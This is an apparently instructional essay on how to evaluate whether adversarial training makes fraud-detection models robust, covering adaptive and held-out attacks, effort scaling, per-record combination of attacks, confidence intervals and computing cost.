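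A long list of attacks doesn't guarantee variety. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* criticises an evaluation that included three gradient attacks so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. For decision trees, which have no gradients, an evolutionary search or an exact solver can replace the optimisation-based attack.

Holding an attack out of training also means keeping it out of model selection. If a developer runs AIS after every pass through the data and keeps the version that resists it best, the developer has in effect trained the detector against AIS. The same is true if the developer fixes a weakness found by a held-out attack, so the next test needs a new one.

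Every attack should run from scratch on each detector, even though it would take much less computing to disguise the frauds once against the ordinary detector and reuse them on the adversarially trained one. The reused frauds exploit the ordinary detector's weaknesses, and the adversarially trained detector may have different ones.

Suppose an attack evades an ordinary detector on 80 of 100 frauds. The evaluator replays those 80 disguised frauds on a second ordinary detector, trained the same way from a different random start, and 35 evade it. The second detector appears to resist 65 frauds where the first resisted 20, a benefit of 45 points, even though it had no adversarial training. An evaluator who replays disguised frauds on an adversarially trained detector can run this control to see how much of the apparent benefit comes from the replay itself.

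Replayed disguises are particularly bad at disproving modest claims of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of robustness below about 50%. Replayed disguises still belong in the test as extra candidates, because any that succeed are real evasions.

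### Adapting the attacks to the trained detector

The attack should target the whole system that a fraudulent payment must get past, including any blocking rules or second model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence that checked each image for signs of attack and was reported to detect 71.4% of attacks. The new attack altered an image until the classifier's raw scores for it matched those for an unaltered image of a different class. Detection fell to 17%, then to zero once the attack also allowed for the random noise that the defence used. The equivalent attack on a fraud detector would match a fraudulent payment's scores to those of a legitimate payment. According to the paper, matching will probably work less well on adversarially trained models, so it should only supplement other attacks.

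**Attacks should work on the difference between the network's raw outputs**, because the fraud score is nearly flat close to 1. One image defence in the same paper produced a raw score near 0 for the chosen class and around −200 for the others. Dividing all the scores by a constant should have made no difference, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, a sign that the loss function was hampering the attack. When the attack instead targeted the quantity the model used to choose a class, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

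**The attack should restart from several points**, because a search that stalls from one may succeed from another. The evaluator should also check every record the attack passes through, since a disguise that worked at step 40 may have stopped working by step 100. For one defence that claimed 57% accuracy, removing an unstable calculation from the attack lowered accuracy to under 20%. Using five random starts, trying each wrong class separately, and counting a success at any step then lowered it to under 5%.

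**Start from similar benign records.** Most attacks start with the fraud and change it to lower its score. An attack can also start with a record that already passes and make it more like the fraud. In the earlier example, AIS stalls because only the combination of shoes, books and toys lowers the score. If the fraud has no history, the attack could instead copy a legitimate buyer's eight interactions, which include those three. If the result passes, the attack then removes interactions one at a time, as long as the score stays below the threshold, and may end with only the three it needs.

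This approach suits the Taobao data because two thirds of the frauds had no recorded interactions, so the fraudster could copy any history that fits the budget. For other frauds, the evaluator should look for legitimate records that resemble the fraud in the fields the attacker can't change. The approach can still fail if the copied record is over budget and every removal pushes the score back above the threshold.

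**If gradients are misleading, the evaluation needs a different attack method.** One defence made its network's output jump after tiny changes to the image, so the gradient at any point was accurate only over a minute distance. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 50.0% accuracy under attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random shifts of the image at each step of its attack, which cut accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training had added almost nothing here, because a model can't learn to resist evasions that the training attack can't find.

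A fraud evaluator could do something similar without gradients. They could add random sets of three or four interactions, record the actual scores, and favour the categories that appear most often in the low-scoring sets.

The evaluator should put as much effort into attacking the ordinary detector as the adversarially trained one. If the evaluator spends a week attacking the trained detector and an hour on the ordinary one, the comparison will understate the benefit of adversarial training.

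### Raising the effort

More steps, more starting points and more candidate changes make an attack more likely to succeed. The evaluator should keep increasing them until the result stops changing, then try a different approach in case the search is stuck. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* documents this process in unusual detail for a group of image classifiers trained to make different predictions from one another. The original evaluation of those classifiers used only ten steps.

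| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack, starting from misclassified images, on those left | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

Running more than 250 steps didn't change the result, so it seemed to have settled at 10%. But restarts and a different kind of attack showed that all the remaining images could still fool the classifiers.

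Accuracy can also stay nearly flat before it collapses. When Simonetto and colleagues tested the RLN network on the botnet data, doubling the evolutionary search from 50 rounds to 100 lowered its accuracy only from 95.8% to 94.0%, but accuracy collapsed at 200 rounds. An evaluator should therefore increase the attack effort at least tenfold before treating a flat result as final.

The measured benefit can go up and then down as effort increases. This made-up example gives the share of frauds caught.

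| Fraud scores requested per record | Ordinary detector | Trained detector | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| 10,000 | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
| 100,000 | 25% | 58% | 33 points |

The attack needs only 1,000 scores to find most evasions of the ordinary detector, but 10,000 to find most evasions of the adversarially trained one. Stopping at 1,000 would nearly double the apparent benefit of adversarial training. An evaluator who plotted only the ordinary detector's results would see them level off after 1,000 scores and might conclude that the attack was strong enough to test both detectors.

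The evaluation should also plot robustness against the budget at several levels of effort. A larger budget gives the attack more records to search, so effort that is adequate at 10 added interactions may be far too low at 50. If raising the effort from 1,000 to 10,000 scores changes the measured robustness at large budgets but not at small ones, only the small-budget figures have stabilized.

The evaluator should first check the uncorrected detection curve for rises, which reveal a poor search. The evaluator can then carry each successful disguise forward to larger budgets, which prevents the final curve from rising.

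### Combining attacks record by record

Fraudsters need only one disguise that works, so a fraud that the detector catches before any attack counts as evaded if at least one attack gets it past the detector.

| Attack | Frauds that evade | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Two | 3, 4 | 80% |
| Three | 5 | 90% |
| All three combined | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

If an evaluator reported the three attacks separately, the lowest robustness figure would be 70%, which is still too high. Averaging the three figures would give 80%, which is even more misleading because each added weak attack would make the detector look safer. The combined result counts fraud 3 only once. The third attack looks the weakest on its own, but it adds as much to the total as the second, because each finds one evasion that no other attack finds.

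To calculate average precision, the evaluator uses the lowest score that any attack found for each fraud. Suppose two frauds score 0.95 and 0.90, and three legitimate payments score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. One attack lowers only the first fraud's score, to 0.50, and another lowers only the second's, to 0.45. Under either attack alone, one fraud ranks first and the other fourth, so average precision is (1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. With the lowest score for each fraud, the frauds rank third and fourth, and average precision is (1/3 + 2/4) / 2, or about 0.42.

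The candidates should include the original fraud with its score, and every candidate must satisfy the domain constraints, preferably because the attack repairs violations as it runs. The evaluation should combine candidates separately for each trained detector, since a disguise that fools the detector from one training run may not fool the detector from another.

### A detector that should fail

An evaluation can also include a fake defence, to check that it can detect a failure. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an undefended network that rounds its outputs very finely. The rounding makes its gradients zero or undefined, so an ordinary gradient attack fails even though the network is no more robust.

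A fraud team can build a control in minutes by rounding the ordinary detector's scores to three decimal places. Apart from frauds right at the threshold, the same disguises evade both versions. If rounding appears to make the detector much more robust, the attacks are faulty, and any benefit they show for adversarial training is suspect. The control also tests search-based attacks, because a search guided only by the rounded score may stop when no single change improves it.

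Passing this control is a modest achievement because rounding is easy to get around. An adversarially trained detector may mislead attacks in ways that are harder to spot.

### Uncertainty in the measured benefit

Fraud is rare, so even a large test set may contain few frauds. Suppose a test set has 200 frauds and we have run the combined attack on both detectors at matched false-positive rates.

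| | Trained detector catches | Trained detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector catches | 48 | 12 |
| Ordinary detector misses | 52 | 88 |

The trained detector catches 100 of the 200 disguised frauds and the ordinary one catches 60, so the measured benefit is 20 percentage points. Only the frauds on which the detectors disagree affect this difference. With b = 52, c = 12 and n = 200, the standard error is

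√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n = √(64 − 8) / 200 ≈ 0.037

An approximate 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 12.7 to 27.3 points of benefit. The whole interval is above the five-point failure margin, so the training passes on this evidence.

With only ten frauds in the same proportions, about the number in each of FraudBench's card-payment test sets, the interval would run from about −13 to +53 points, and the approximation would be poor. An interval of plus or minus five points would require about 430 frauds.

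No equally simple formula gives an interval for the difference in average precision, but the evaluator can estimate one by resampling. This means drawing a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference between the detectors from the stored scores, so no attack has to run again. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate interval. If several frauds come from the same card or gang, the evaluator should draw whole cards or gangs, because those frauds are not independent.

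The interval accounts only for chance variation in which frauds are in the test set. Results also vary between training runs, so the evaluator should train several detectors of each kind and publish the benefit for every pair. The interval also doesn't account for evasions that the attacks missed. If a better attack would evade the adversarially trained detector on 40 more of the 200 frauds, but the ordinary one on no more, the true benefit is zero, even though the interval is well above zero. Verification on a sample of frauds can limit this error if the model is small enough.

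### Operating threshold and computing cost

Average precision covers thresholds that the bank would never use, so the report should also give recall and false alarms at the operating threshold, with and without an attack. Zeng and colleagues recommend adding the share of attacked records that are valid and the share of changed predictions that come from valid records. Those figures help readers tell whether the detector is robust or the attack produced mostly impossible records. The report should give all these results for both detectors.

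Computing time belongs in the report because robustness figures mean little unless readers know how much effort went into the attacks. Testing three ordinary and three adversarially trained detectors on 1,000 frauds requires 6,000 runs of each attack. At the speeds Guo and colleagues measured for a budget of 30, running AIS and R3 once per record against each detector would take about 20 days on one machine, or about a day on 20 machines. Using five starting points would raise this to about five days on 20 machines.

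For results at a fixed threshold, the evaluator can save time as CAA does, by running the fastest attack first and trying slower ones only on the frauds that are still detected. This saves less time on robust detectors, where the fastest attack fails more often. In Simonetto and colleagues' test of TabTransformer on the botnet data, the gradient attack found no evasions, and CAA took 110 seconds, compared with 98 for the evolutionary search alone. For average precision, every attack has to run on every fraud, because a later attack may push a record that already evades detection further down the ranking.

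### Realistic attackers and strong searches

Strong attacks don't closely resemble real fraud, because fraudsters can't get 12,000 scores per record from the detector as AIS does. A bank that prepares for strong attacks may give up some detection of ordinary fraud for protection it doesn't need. Each extra round of testing also takes computing time and skilled staff.

An evaluation should separate what the attacker may do from how well the evaluator searches. The limits on the attacker should be realistic about which fields the fraudster can change, how much this costs, and which records are possible. Within those limits, a stronger search gives a more accurate measurement. The 12,000 attempts in AIS are the evaluator's search for a disguise that a fraudster could use, perhaps after buying it from someone else or finding it by luck, and don't represent the fraudster's own attempts. But letting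 an attack produce impossible records changes what the evaluation measures without making it more accurate.

Strong attacks can also be simple. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found attacks that were simpler and more effective than those the original evaluators had used. One defense had three networks vote on each image. An attack that averaged the networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD reduced the defense's accuracy to 1.5%.

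The objection is stronger when training makes evasions harder to find without removing them. Suppose a fraudster loses five cards on average before finding a disguise that fools the ordinary detector, and 50 before finding one that fools the trained detector. A search with unlimited access to the scores would find both disguises and show no benefit from training, but many fraudsters would give up before losing 50 cards. The value of this protection depends on how long the disguise stays secret, because once a fraudster finds it and sells it, buyers don't have to lose any cards to find it themselves.

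A bank should therefore also run a test in which the attacker has realistic access, and count the payments refused before the first success. That result can support a claim that training makes fraud harder to commit, but a claim that training removed the evasions needs the stronger test. The evaluator can stop strengthening that test when neither a tenfold increase in effort nor a new kind of attack moves the measured benefit across the failure margin. If the computing time runs out first, the report should call the benefit provisional and state the effort reached.
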